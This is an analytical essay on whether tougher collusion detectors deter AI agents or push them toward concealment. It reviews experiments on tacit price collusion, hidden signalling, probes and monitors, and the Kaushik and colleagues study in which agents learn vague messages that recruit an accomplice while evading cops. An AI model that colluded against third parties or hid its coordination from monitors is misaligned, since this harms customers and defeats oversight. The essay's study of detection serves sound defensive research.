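# Do Tougher Collusion Detectors Push AI Agents Toward Harder-to-Detect Coordination?

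## Collusion among AI agents, its detectors and three possible responses

Collusion among AI agents is coordination that harms a third party or breaks the rules set by whoever deployed the agents. Here, an AI agent is a large language model with software that lets it plan, use tools, observe the results and try again. Companies have begun to let such agents set prices, bid, trade and divide up work, often alongside other companies' agents. When the same agents interact repeatedly, they can settle into arrangements that harm others, such as inflated prices for customers.

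A collusion detector is any procedure that flags suspected collusion. A better detector might reduce collusion, or it might lead colluders to collude in ways it misses, a worry that is older than AI and familiar from cartel enforcement. People disagree partly about the facts and partly because they use "collusion", "detect" and "push toward concealment" in several senses.

### What counts as collusion

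Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) write in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* that economists usually define collusion as a coordinated departure from prescribed rules by several actors to gain an advantage at others' expense. Some traditional elements of collusion are hard to apply to software. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, start from a 2023 definition by Foxabbott and colleagues, which lists secret agreement, intention and mutual benefit at a victim's expense. Foxabbott and colleagues then drop secrecy and intention because the harm is the same without them. Rose and colleagues also drop the requirement that the colluders benefit according to their own preferences, since nobody knows whether a language model has stable preferences. They point to the July 2026 incident in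 which OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where no agent was obviously better off and what mattered was the harm to the outside party. The definition at the start of this section follows them on that point.

Overt collusion is collusion arranged in messages that an observer can read and understand. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) simulated teams that had to share out tasks, and told two members to maximise their own joint reward. On a private channel that the auditors could read, one proposed to the other that they keep nudging the rest of the team "so we stay clear of the heavy poster work". Whether collusion is overt depends on the observer, since the teammates who ended up with the posters could not see this message.

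Agents can also reach such deals without being told to collude. In Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, three agents queued for one processor that had too few cheap hours for all of them, and an agent that had finished a stage could move one other agent to the front. In four of six trials, agent A used this move, always choosing C over B, and several logs recorded forming an alliance as the reason. When the move was free, A and C tended to finish within budget while B failed. No rule forbade this, so the definition of collusion has to cover harm to a third party as well as rule-breaking.

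Agents sustain tacit collusion by watching and responding to one another's actions, without stating an agreement. In the standard example, from *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two pricing agents in a repeated market and told each, in lay terms, to maximise long-run profit. The agents could communicate only through their prices, and nothing in the instructions hinted at collusion. Prices still climbed quickly above the competitive level, and under one wording of the instructions profits came close to what a monopolist would earn. The result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2.

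Hidden collusion is collusion arranged through communication whose meaning is concealed from the observer. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) gave the first formal account of it for current language models. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) uses a rigged procurement auction as a motivating scenario. The suppliers' agents have settled the outcome among themselves, and the buyer sees only well-formed bids.

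High prices alone do not prove tacit collusion. A cartel holds together because members who undercut the others are punished, so Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test for the punishment directly. They copy a running market, force one seller in the copy to cut its price for a single period, and compare the rival's next move in the two versions. If both sellers were charging 1.81 and the forced cut is to 1.63, an enforcing rival drops to 1.63 in the copy and stays at 1.81 in the original. They trained small models against two kinds of rival and then paired each model with itself. Both pairings could earn nearly full cartel profits, but one kind of agent ignored the forced cut, while the other could match it in full and enforced the high price in four of nine training runs. Customers pay the same in either market, but only the market with enforcement contains tacit collusion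 as defined here.

### What detectors read

Detectors differ first in their raw material: messages, actions, written reasoning or the internal activity of the model.

A message detector is often another language model that reads the conversation and judges whether anyone is colluding. Colluders may give it little evidence, because they need not say much. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) simulated committees of three to eight agents that debated for four rounds and then voted. A hidden subset had private instructions to steer the vote. In 57 percent of 1,000 attempts, no colluder publicly argued for the target option before the vote. The better of two language-model judges caught 25 percent of attempts and wrongly flagged 1 percent of innocent committees. A classifier that knew only which option each member had publicly favoured caught 5 percent. Mohsin and Rahman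 treat 5 percent as roughly the most that can be detected from the public record, but the judge's higher figure suggests that wording and tone also carry some evidence.

Action detectors analyze what agents do rather than what they write. In markets, they are usually screens, which are statistical tests for suspicious patterns in prices or bids. For shared work, Nakamura and colleagues compute how much reward each agent forgoes compared with its best available choice, then check whether the suspected coalition forgoes less than the other agents. Evidence from actions and evidence from text often disagree. When the researchers gave two agents a private channel and no instruction to collude, the pair's advantage over its teammates rose in 11 of 19 models, while the score for collusive conversation rose by a full point (on a scale of 0 to 5) in only two. The gap may reflect collusion that never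 appears in the text, but this evidence is weaker than it looks, because random variation alone would produce a rise in about half of the models. The opposite mismatch also occurred, when agents planned to collude in their messages but then often chose innocent actions.

Written reasoning is the text a model produces while reaching a decision. In the pricing experiment of *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), every agent returns a short plan and a short "insight" with its price, and those notes are its only memory beyond a table of the last 20 periods. A detector can search such notes for signs of coordination, but researchers disagree about how far to trust them. Fish and colleagues reset their market to an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with others that advised against price wars. Prices rose substantially, which shows that the notes influence behavior. Tran and Yu found that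 most agents that wrote about price wars never waged one. These findings are compatible, because a note may shift a price without accurately describing how the agent would treat a rival that undercuts it.

Internal activity is the pattern of numbers inside the model as it writes. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise a property, here collusion, from those numbers. Rose and colleagues tested detectors on a card game in which agents signalled covertly. Claude Sonnet, reading transcripts with some examples of collusion provided, caught 11 of 20 colluding runs. The best probe-based method on each of four models separated colluding from honest groups almost perfectly. Mohsin and Rahman then showed that such probes mostly detect that an agent has been told to collude. When they added agents that refused the same instruction, a published probe design could not tell the refusers from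 the colluders. Probes also need access to the model's internals, which a company never has for its suppliers' or competitors' agents.

These detectors are measured by their detection rate, the share of actual collusion they flag, and their false-positive rate, the share of innocent cases they flag. Most detectors produce a score and flag cases above a threshold that the operator chooses. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without the false-positive rate. One of Mohsin and Rahman's probes would rank a random colluding committee above a random innocent one 91 percent of the time, but at a threshold that flags 1 percent of innocent committees, it catches 45 percent of collusion attempts.

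When collusion is rare, even a detector with a low false-positive rate can flag more innocent interactions than collusive ones. The strongest probe in the committee experiments, when scored just before the vote, caught 86 percent of collusive cases at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. If 100 of 10,000 interactions were collusive, a detector with those rates would flag 86 collusive interactions and 99 innocent ones. An operator who punished on the flag alone would be wrong more often than right, and one who investigated first would punish fewer than 86 cases.

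### Three meanings of "harder to detect"

If the collusion that remains after a new detector is introduced is called "harder to detect", this could mean that the colluders now exchange signals the detector misses, so its detection rate falls. Better instruments might help, such as a probe where a transcript reader has failed.

"Harder to detect" could also describe conduct in plain view that is harder to prove. Prices in a shop or a marketplace are public, so it is easy to see them rise together. But firms with no shared understanding also move their prices together, because each is responding to the same market. In the pricing game that Tran and Yu use, a seller that cares only about current profit responds to a rival's price cut by lowering its own price by 29 to 44 percent as much. Idowu and colleagues point out that agents built on the same underlying model may act alike merely because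 of shared training. Algorithms therefore blur the evidence that separates parallel conduct from agreement. *Institutional AI* (2026) traces this difficulty through the legal literature. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a marketplace where each sales agent learns that undercutting is futile. The customers overpay, no message records a deal, and the collusion is hard to establish afterwards. A more sensitive detector applied to the same prices adds little. A different kind of evidence would help, such as how sellers respond to a forced price cut in a copy of the market.

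It could also describe a lawful substitute with the same effect. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) notes that many jurisdictions outlaw only explicit agreements reached through overt communication. Two firms that stop phoning each other and start following each other's prices may therefore escape the law without lowering any price. Regulators may document everything the firms do and still have no offence to charge. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues that the law tolerates tacit collusion only because it was difficult, unstable and error-prone among humans, and that this may not hold for AI agents. The remedy in this case is a new rule, which a private operator can write more easily than a legislature because a marketplace's terms may ban what competition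 law permits. The operator then has to prove a breach, which brings back the problem of ambiguous prices.

### A model of the choice

A sanction is supposed to push the expected payoff of collusion below the payoff of complying, in the formulation of Idowu and colleagues. A small model extends that idea to an agent with a second way to offend. The agent can collude overtly, collude in a concealed way, or stop. Write V for the gain from collusion, p for the chance of being caught, F for the penalty and k for the cost of concealment, with the subscripts o and c for overt and concealed. The three options pay:

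- overt collusion: V_o − p_o F
- concealed collusion: V_c − k − p_c F
- stopping: 0

The penalty might be a fine on the firm, a deduction from the agent's reward or exclusion from a platform. "Caught" means flagged and penalised, so p is the detection rate multiplied by the chance that a flag leads to a penalty. In the model, the agent acts as if it compared payoffs, whether or not a language model really deliberates this way.

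Suppose overt collusion gains the agent 10 and concealed collusion gains it 6, assuming that partners who must disguise their messages coordinate less well. Suppose also that concealment takes 1 off the agent's payoff and that the penalty is 20. The table shows how the agent fares as detection improves in two steps.

| Chance of being caught, overt (p_o) | Chance of being caught, concealed (p_c) | Overt pays | Concealed pays | Best option |
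|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 8 | 4 | Collude overtly |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | −2 | 4 | Collude in a concealed way |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | −2 | −1 | Stop |

The agent responds to the first improvement by concealing its collusion, because the detector now catches far more overt collusion but no more of the concealed kind. It stops colluding after the second improvement, which also increases detection of concealed collusion.

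By the same formulas, concealment is more profitable than overt collusion once the gap p_o − p_c exceeds (V_o − V_c + k)/F, which is 5/20, or 0.25. With p_c at 0.05, the agent therefore switches to concealment when p_o passes 0.3, although overt collusion remains profitable until p_o reaches 0.5. Concealment is more profitable than stopping as long as p_c stays below (V_c − k)/F, which is also 0.25. If a detector catches at least a quarter of concealed collusion, this agent has no reason to hide, however well the detector catches overt collusion.

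If the penalty F rises instead, with the chances of being caught at their original 0.1 and 0.05, overt collusion remains the better option until F reaches 100, where both forms yield exactly zero. Above that, the agent stops colluding without ever having switched to concealed collusion. The two forms reach zero at the same penalty only because of the numbers chosen. In general, displacement, a shift of wrongdoing to another form in response to enforcement, comes from the gap between the two chances of being caught.

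All three meanings of "harder to detect" affect the term p_c F. Conduct that is hard to see has a low detection rate. Conduct that is hard to prove is flagged, but the flags seldom lead to a penalty. A lawful substitute carries no penalty, so in the example its payoff is 6 − 1 = 5 regardless of the detector, and more detection does not make the agent stop.

### What "pushes agents toward concealment" can claim

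The weakest reading of the phrase is that the hidden share of collusion rises, which can happen without any agent changing its behaviour. If a system contains 80 overt and 20 hidden cases of collusion, and a detector removes 60 of the overt ones, the hidden share rises from 20 to 50 percent while the number of hidden cases stays at 20. This is a selection effect, and it would be odd to count it against the detector.

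A stronger reading is that the number of hidden collusion cases rises above 20 because some agents have switched to hidden collusion. The strongest is that total harm rises, and only this would make a tougher detector a mistake.

In the worked example, all collusion shifts from open to hidden when p_o rises from 0.1 to 0.6. But the gain from collusion falls from 10 to 6, so if victims' losses move with the colluders' gains, the victims lose less than they did when the agent colluded openly. Evidence that agents have switched to concealment therefore doesn't show that the detector backfired unless total harm also rose.

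This step assumes that collusion involves a single decision, as it does in the model. If collusion continues until someone catches it, and p is the chance of detection in each round, overt collusion at p = 0.1 lasts ten rounds on average and gains 100 in total, while concealed collusion at p = 0.05 lasts twenty rounds and gains 120. A scheme that gains less per round can therefore do more harm by lasting longer, so judging total harm requires an estimate of how long concealed collusion lasts as well as how much it gains.

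### Three views and what divides them

One view is that detection deters collusion. A higher chance of being caught lowers the expected gain from colluding, and most of the collusion that the detector suppresses does not return in another form. A second view is that detection favours concealment, because agents that can collude in several ways will keep using whichever way the detector catches least. A third is that the result depends on how the detector is built and used, for example whether it covers more than one kind of evidence and whether an honest firm can be sure of passing it.

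Much of the dispute is about the size of terms in the model. One is V_c, which depends on how well concealed collusion works. If V_c is close to V_o, colluders lose little by hiding and their victims gain little from it. Another is k, the loss from concealment, which is near zero for a language model that can disguise a message with no loss of quality, but higher for one that garbles half its signals. People also disagree about whether detectors that raise p_o raise p_c too, by catching concealed collusion. The evidence so far is mixed, since probes can catch covert signalling that transcript readers miss, but only an operator with access to the models can use them.

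Agents may choose their response to a detector or acquire it in training, and if they acquire it, the model may not apply. To weigh a penalty in advance, an agent has to know that the detector exists and believe that it works. Training against a detector, which uses its verdict as a reward, penalty or filter to change the agent, requires no such awareness. Reid and colleagues warn operators not to optimise agents against a monitor of their messages, because the training weakens whatever the monitor flags and leaves the collusion it misses unpenalised.

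## The case that tougher detection deters

The deterrence view rests on an economic theory of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, the economist Gary Becker (1974) assumed that people commit an offence when they expect more utility from it than from any other use of their time and resources. On this account, criminals differ from other people in what they stand to gain or lose, rather than in their basic motivation.

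Write Y for the income from an offence, f for the punishment in money terms, p for the probability of conviction and U for the utility of a given income. The expected utility of the offence is:

pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

Raising p makes it more likely that the offender keeps only Y − f instead of Y. The offence becomes less attractive, so some people who were nearly indifferent about committing it do something else, and offences fall.

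Becker also considered the common belief among judges that making punishment more certain deters more than making it more severe. In his theory, this is true only if offenders like risk. For a risk-neutral offender, a 10 percent rise in the probability of punishment has the same effect as a 10 percent rise in its severity, so a better detector has no built-in advantage over a heavier penalty.

Becker's theory, applied to colluding agents, predicts less overt collusion when p_o rises, but it also allows for a switch to concealed collusion. Becker himself expected offenders to substitute one victim for another, so that one person's precautions would reduce offences against that person by more than the same precautions by everyone would reduce total offences. To predict less collusion overall, proponents of deterrence have to show that most colluders who give up the overt form would rather stop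 than hide.

### Why hiding may not pay

Colluders have to agree on what to do and then check that everyone does it. Concealment makes both harder.

Agreeing on a price can be hard even when partners can communicate openly. In *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2011) had pairs of people set prices in a laboratory market. Pairs that chose to form a cartel had 30 seconds to exchange proposals for a minimum price, and the two ended up naming exactly the same price in 47.9 percent of cases. Partners who have to disguise their proposals, or infer them from each other's prices, have more ways to misunderstand each other.

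Becker treated a cartel as a small enforcement system. A member that undercuts the agreed price commits an "offense" against the others, who must discover and punish it at their own expense. If they cannot go to court, they have to use means such as price-cutting, which also hurt the members doing the punishing. Concealment makes cheating harder to discover, because when a member lowers its price after an ambiguous signal, the others cannot tell whether it cheated or misread the signal. If they punish every price drop, they start price wars by mistake, but if they never punish one, cheating becomes safe.

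People seem to lose a lot when they try to collude without talking. Firms keep discussing prices with competitors despite heavy fines, which would be odd if they could do as well without talking. The subjects in the laboratory market could have avoided all risk of a fine by colluding tacitly, but they seemed unable to. This evidence may not carry over to AI agents. Fish and colleagues' pricing agents reached high prices without communicating, so in a market like theirs an agent might lose little by giving up overt messages.

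An offender blocked from one crime also has to find a substitute. Clarke and Weisburd (1994), in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, argue that criminologists expected displacement because they explained crime mainly by offenders' dispositions, which would lead a blocked offender to commit some other crime. If opportunities matter too, displacement depends on whether another crime offers roughly the same benefits without much more risk or effort. After Germany required motorcyclists to wear helmets, motorcycle thefts fell, and thefts of cars and bicycles did not rise substantially. Clarke and Weisburd suggest that cars were harder to steal, bicycles were less useful, and neither offered the same thrill. Colluding agents face a further obstacle because their partners must interpret any disguised message the same way they do.

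### Caution beyond the detector's reach

Offenders rarely know exactly where enforcement ends, so they may also hold back where nobody is watching. Clarke and Weisburd call this diffusion of benefits, a fall in wrongdoing beyond the places or methods that enforcement targeted. They describe two ways it can happen.

Detection can deter offenses it doesn't cover when offenders overestimate the risk of being caught. A bus company in the north of England put live cameras on two of its 80 double-deckers and dummy cameras on three more, and vandalism fell sharply across the whole fleet. A university library installed a security system that could detect stolen books but not stolen cassettes, and thefts of both fell about equally. In parts of New Jersey, annoying phone calls fell by about 20 percent after Caller-ID was introduced, although only 1 or 2 percent of customers had the device.

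In the second, offenders decide the crime is no longer worth the effort. On a British housing estate, burglars had been breaking into homes to empty coin-operated gas and electricity meters. The authorities replaced the meters only in homes that had already been burgled, but the risk of burglary fell across the estate because burglars could no longer count on finding a meter full of cash.

Under this argument, an agent's response depends on its own estimate of p_c, the probability that concealed collusion is detected. In the worked example, an agent that wrongly estimates p_c at 0.3 stops colluding, even if the detector catches only 5 percent of concealed collusion.

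This mistake may not last. Well-publicised arrests and a tour of local schools with one of the camera buses helped the bus company, and Clarke and Weisburd accept that children might eventually have discovered the bluff. An agent that gets feedback from thousands of interactions could learn a detector's real limits much sooner. The evidence for diffusion was also thin when Clarke and Weisburd wrote, because researchers had found it by accident while studying something else.

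### Why colluders may be easier to deter than lone offenders

Unlike a lone burglar, who stops when burglary no longer pays, a cartel can fail while it is still profitable, because one member may earn more by cheating or fear that another member will cheat.

The payoffs in Bigoni and colleagues' experiment can show how much difference this makes. Two firms earned 100 each per round when they competed and 180 each when they both charged 9, the most profitable joint price. If one firm charged 7 while its partner stayed at 9, it earned 296 and the partner earned 20. Each round had an 85 percent chance of being followed by another, so a firm could expect 5.67 more rounds with the same partner.

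Suppose that each round of collusion costs each member an expected fine of x, and that the cartel ends for good once a partner notices cheating. Collusion pays better than competition as long as x is below 80, so a lone offender with the same gain would stop once x reached 80. But a cartel member that cheats gains 116 immediately and then loses 80 − x in each later round. Cheating is the better choice when those later losses, valued at 5.67 × (80 − x), are less than 116, which is true when x exceeds about 60. The cartel therefore breaks down at an expected fine about a quarter lower than the one needed to stop a lone offender.

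If the partner notices cheating only half the time, as it might when signals are ambiguous, the limit drops to about 39. But hiding also lowers the expected fine, so a concealed cartel survives if that fine falls further than its tolerance for fines.

Cartel members must also trust one another not to confess. In the laboratory market, a fine deterred cartels even when the authority had no chance of finding them on its own. The effect was much stronger under a leniency programme, which spared the first member to report. A detector may make members trust one another even less. Bigoni and colleagues cite a 2013 model by Joseph Harrington in which each member gets private hints about how likely the authority is to catch the cartel. A member that sees the risk rising may report first because it fears that a partner is about to do so.

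The option to report can also strengthen a cartel. When fines were low and there was no leniency, subjects used reports to punish partners who had undercut them, which helped keep members to the agreement.

In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a reporting scheme for robots, vehicles and other AI agents that act in the physical world. Each agent pays a deposit when it joins. The system rewards agents that report collusion and penalises those they identify. In simulations and physical tests, teams using the scheme performed about as well as teams without collusion. The scheme assumes that agents rationally pursue their own payoffs, and it is uncertain whether language models do.

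Drexler (2025), in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, argues more broadly that designers can keep collusion fragile even among AI systems far more capable than people. Designers can use many systems with different histories and opposed objectives, restrict communication between them, and arrange the work so that a single defector is enough to stop the collusion. Critics reply that if very capable systems would all gain from cooperating, they are likely to find a way, perhaps one the designers never considered.

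### What happens if some colluders switch

Tougher detection can reduce total harm even if some agents switch to concealed collusion. Let s be the share of overt colluders that switch to concealment instead of stopping, and h the harm done by a concealed scheme as a fraction of that done by an overt one. If overt collusion disappears, the remaining harm is s × h times the original amount, so total harm falls whenever s × h is below 1. For example, if 40 percent switch and their concealed schemes do 60 percent as much harm, 24 percent of the original harm remains.

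The value of h has to reflect how long schemes last. In the earlier example of collusion that continues until someone catches it, h would be 1.2 if harm is proportional to the colluders' gains. In that case, total harm still falls as long as fewer than 83 percent of colluders switch.

Clarke and Weisburd call displacement "benign" when, for example, a less serious crime replaces a more serious one. Reviews collected by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing suggest that displacement to nearby places is usually smaller than the reduction in crime at the target. But total displacement is hard to measure. Clarke and Weisburd quote the criminologist Ken Pease's warning that if burglars turned to a mix of robbery, cheque fraud and drug dealing, the normal variation in crime rates would hide even complete displacement.

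Detection may also limit the harm done by cartels that keep colluding. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, summarises a 2005 model by Harrington in which a cartel sets prices knowing that the authorities may catch it. If the damages it would owe grow with the overcharge, a higher probability of detection lowers the price the cartel settles on. A fixed fine by itself has no effect on that price. A platform that imposed the same penalty for small and large overcharges would therefore lose this benefit, however good its detector was.

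### Agents that do not anticipate punishment

The main objection is that Becker's reasoning applies only to offenders who respond to the prospect of punishment, and an AI agent may not. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* describes an experiment in which a language model acting as a "Warden" fined pricing agents. The fines generally had only a minor effect on collusion, but they were just a few percent of profits, so an agent that weighed them might still have chosen to collude.

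Becker said the theory does not require perfect knowledge or fast calculation, and he doubted that impulsive offenders respond less than calculating ones. Estimates for seven major felonies in the United States did not show clearly weaker responses for murder and assault than for robbery and burglary. This somewhat supports applying the theory to people who do not plan carefully, though those people could still fear prison.

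A stronger reply is that detection can reduce harm without deterring anyone. Becker noted that imprisonment prevents offences because prisoners are not free to commit them. Similarly, an operator can block a suspicious bid, close a channel or replace an agent. If collusion continues until it is detected, raising the chance of detection from 0.1 to 0.6 per round cuts its average length from ten rounds to fewer than two. At a gain of 10 per round, the colluders' total gain falls from 100 to about 17, even though they behave as before until they are stopped.

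This reply assumes that the operator's intervention lasts. Cahyono (2026) tested this assumption in *Sticky Collusion* with pairs of agents that checked each other's coding work. The rules allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after receiving a complete log, but the channel between them was too small to carry one. Agents could therefore comply only by rejecting the work, though accepting it usually earned more. Once both agents had accepted in two rounds, Cahyono wiped one agent's memory, in effect replacing it with a newcomer.

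When the reward had stopped, no pair colluded again. The newcomer always rejected, although the remaining colluder still accepted between 56 and 99 percent of the time, depending on the model. When the reward continued, collusion returned within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs with GPT-6-Luna, 13 of 15 with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and all 15 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. When Cahyono replaced both agents, it returned in only 2 of 15 GPT runs and 4 of 15 Gemini runs, but again in all 15 DeepSeek runs. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer was a different model, which is a reason not to rely on diversity alone, one of the protections Drexler proposes.

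Fixing the cause worked better. When Cahyono planted faulty work and told the colluding agents that complete logs could now get through, they accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces. An operator who removes colluders but leaves the incentive in place may have to keep removing their replacements. Removal also stops only the collusion that the detector flags, so well-concealed schemes would continue.

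## The case that tougher detection favours concealment

A detector that removes only the collusion it flags leaves concealed schemes in place, and these could then spread in several ways. Colluders may compare methods and switch to one the detector misses. Operators may copy whichever concealed schemes survive after overt ones disappear. Penalties may also train agents out of the conduct a detector recognises while leaving other forms of collusion intact. These mechanisms need different conditions, so ruling out one does not rule out the others.

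### Switching methods

In Becker's theory, the authorities set the chance of punishment and the offender decides only whether to offend. Sanchirico (2006) objects in *Detection Avoidance* that enforcement depends as much on violators' efforts to escape capture as on the government's efforts to catch them, and that theorists had largely ignored what violators do.

Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, models offenders who can pay to lower their chance of capture. Because these efforts are costly, the highest possible fine is not always best in this model. The simplest theory recommends the highest fine because raising a fine costs the authorities little, while catching more offenders takes more police.

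Suppose an agent has a 30 percent chance of paying a fine for collusion and can cut it to 10 percent by spending 2 on concealment. With a fine of 5, hiding lowers the expected fine by only 1, so the agent doesn't hide. With a fine of 20, hiding lowers the expected fine by 4, so it does. If hiding were impossible, quadrupling the fine would raise the expected cost of collusion from 1.5 to 6. Because the agent can hide, the cost rises only to 4, half of which is spending on concealment. An agent that gains 5 from collusion would therefore continue, whereas it would have stopped if it couldn't hide.

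Better detection of overt collusion has no further effect on this agent. If the operator doubles the chance of catching overt schemes to 60 percent, the agent's costs stay at 4. To raise them, the operator has to catch more concealed schemes, and the agent may respond by paying for better concealment. Some of what both sides spend then goes into a contest over concealment without reducing collusion.

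An operator could punish concealment itself, as courts punish obstruction of justice. But *(Non)Regulable Avoidance and the Perils of Punishment* points out that authorities cannot punish every way of avoiding punishment, such as never creating incriminating evidence. Deterring the kinds they can punish therefore doesn't necessarily reduce avoidance overall. A platform that banned encrypted messages between agents, for example, would still find it hard to ban them from saying too little.

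### Selection without intent

An agent that does not know about the detector has no reason to switch methods. Hidden collusion can still become more common, because overt colluders are more likely to be caught and removed.

Suppose 100 groups of agents are colluding, 90 overtly and 10 in hidden ways. A detector removes 80 percent of the overt groups and 10 percent of the hidden ones, which leaves 18 overt and 9 hidden. The hidden share rises from 10 to 33 percent, even though there is one fewer hidden group and no agent has changed its behaviour.

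Suppose operators fill the 73 empty places with copies of the surviving groups. A third of the survivors are hidden colluders, so the new population of 100 has 33 hidden groups. The table shows what happens if the detector keeps the same rates.

| Rounds of detection | Hidden share | Hidden groups if nobody replaces the removed ones | Hidden groups if operators copy survivors back to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
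| 0 | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 33% | 9 | 33 |
| 2 | 69% | 8 | 69 |
| 3 | 91% | 7 | 91 |

The hidden share is the same with or without copying. A hidden group has a 90 percent chance of surviving a round and an overt group has a 20 percent chance, so each round multiplies the ratio of hidden to overt groups by 4.5. With copying, the number of hidden groups rises as well as their share. New colluders from elsewhere would have a weaker effect. If the 73 newcomers had the original mix of nine overt groups to one hidden, there would be 16 hidden groups after the first round instead of 33.

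Several common practices in AI development resemble copying. A developer may retrain a model on transcripts that passed a check, choose among model versions that passed it, or reuse a prompt that has never set off an alarm. People can easily duplicate or modify agents, which Idowu and colleagues list as an open problem for anti-collusion measures. An operator can run many copies of an agent that has passed a test, which isn't possible with a human cartel that has survived an investigation.

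This example exaggerates the danger because it leaves out honest agents. Suppose there are also 900 honest groups, and the detector wrongly removes 1 percent of them. The survivors are then 891 honest, 18 overt and 9 hidden groups. If operators copy survivors at random until there are 1,000 groups again, just under 10 will be hidden, slightly fewer than at the start. Hidden collusion spreads only if operators copy colluders more often than honest agents, which could happen if they favour the agents that earn the most. If operators rebuilt the whole population of 1,000 from copies, and made twice as many copies of each surviving colluding group as of each honest one, there would be 19 hidden groups after one round.

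### Learning from penalties

Training can also change a single model's behaviour, because reinforcement learning makes rewarded conduct more likely and penalised conduct less likely. Training against a detector therefore suppresses the collusion that the detector flags, while the reward for profit still reinforces collusion that it misses.

Tougher detection can favour concealment only if the model colludes in a hidden way at least occasionally, because training cannot reinforce conduct that never occurs. This claim has been tested in experiments that penalise models for what they write in their reasoning.

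### When a partner understands but an observer cannot prove it

Colluders need a way to coordinate without being punished. A partner can often act on weaker evidence than an observer needs to punish, so they may not need a secret code.

Pinker, Nowak and Lee (2008), in *The logic of indirect speech*, analyse the case of a driver who has run a red light and is thinking of bribing the police officer, but does not know whether the officer is corrupt. A corrupt officer would accept an explicit offer, but an honest one would arrest the driver for bribery. A veiled offer, such as asking to settle the matter on the spot, also works with a corrupt officer. An honest officer may understand it equally well but cannot prove it was a bribe, so just writes the ticket.

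Suppose the bribe costs 50, the ticket 150 and an arrest 1,050, and half of all officers are honest. Saying nothing costs the driver 150. On average, an explicit offer costs 550 and a veiled one 100. If an arrest cost 10,000, an explicit offer would cost far more, but a veiled one would still cost 100.

The veiled offer is best only because the two kinds of officer have different thresholds for acting. If the model instead assumes that both respond to a remark in the same way, with a probability that rises in proportion to its directness, the driver should either say nothing or be as explicit as possible. With the figures above, silence is better if more than 10 percent of officers are honest. Pinker and colleagues argue that real thresholds differ because innocent drivers sometimes make the same ambiguous remarks. An honest officer who arrests someone for such a remark risks an accusation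 of false arrest, while a corrupt one faces different risks and rewards.

*What happens in vagueness* (Massenkoff, DeScioli and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea with people. In its game, a schemer and an accomplice could coordinate to take money from a third player. Schemers were more likely to send a vague message when a player acting as a cop was watching, and the message usually still recruited the accomplice. When schemers wrote their own messages, they also wrote vaguer ones under observation and still recruited their accomplices.

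*Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026) adapted this game for AI agents. The schemer and accomplice start with 40 points each and can each give up 10 to join a theft. If both join, each ends with 80 points, but a player who joins alone ends with 30. A cop reads the schemer's message and can deduct up to 35 points from the schemer.

A hint is enough for the accomplice because the payoffs favour taking a chance. If it believes that the schemer will join with probability q, joining earns it 80q + 30(1 − q) on average, compared with 40 for staying out, so it should join once q exceeds 20 percent. Observers often require much more certainty. *The Blackstone ratio, modified* (Mungan, 2026) starts from the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. An observer who took this ratio literally and counted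 a wrongful punishment as ten times as bad as a wrongful escape would punish only when more than 10/11, or about 91 percent, sure of guilt. In this game, a message that left both listeners between 20 and 91 percent sure would recruit the accomplice and go unpunished. Kaushik and colleagues call such a range the "Blackstone band", borrowing Mungan's term.

The experiment tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the schemer first had to choose between ready-made messages. Without a cop, all three models almost always proposed the theft directly. With a cop present, Gemini moved furthest towards vague messages, followed by Claude, while GPT-5.1 moved more towards declining the theft. Accomplices joined almost as often after a vague message as after a direct one, and cops deducted fewer points for it. The cops identified the vague message as an attempt to collude in 81 to 99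 percent of their reasoning traces, and when they held back, they cited its deniability.

Schemers had more difficulty writing a suitable message than choosing one. When they wrote their own under observation, Claude combined an indirect message with an intention to steal in 9 of 50 trials, GPT-5.1 did so once and Gemini never did. Only 17 of the 50 GPT-5.1 schemers intended to steal, which fits the deterrence view better than the concealment view. Schemers then received 50 rounds of feedback, with instructions to find wording that drew small deductions but still recruited the accomplice. Claude's and Gemini's messages became less direct, and their earnings rose. GPT-5.1 gained little, because it lost about as much from failed coordination as it saved in deductions. Because these agents were told to avoid punishment, the result shows what they could learn to do but not whether they would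 do it unprompted.

In another of Kaushik and colleagues' experiments, the monitors often failed to notice the collusion. Two agents with a hidden role had to identify each other in a public work channel shared with one to five ordinary colleagues. Without guidance on how to signal, only Gemini pairs succeeded more often than chance, in 37 to 70 percent of trials depending on group size. At a false-positive rate of 5 percent, monitors caught 17 to 45 percent of the successful pairs. When given descriptions of typical signals, they still caught only 27 to 54 percent. Better recognition could help monitors catch these pairs, but it would do little about the cops that already understood the message and chose a lighter penalty.

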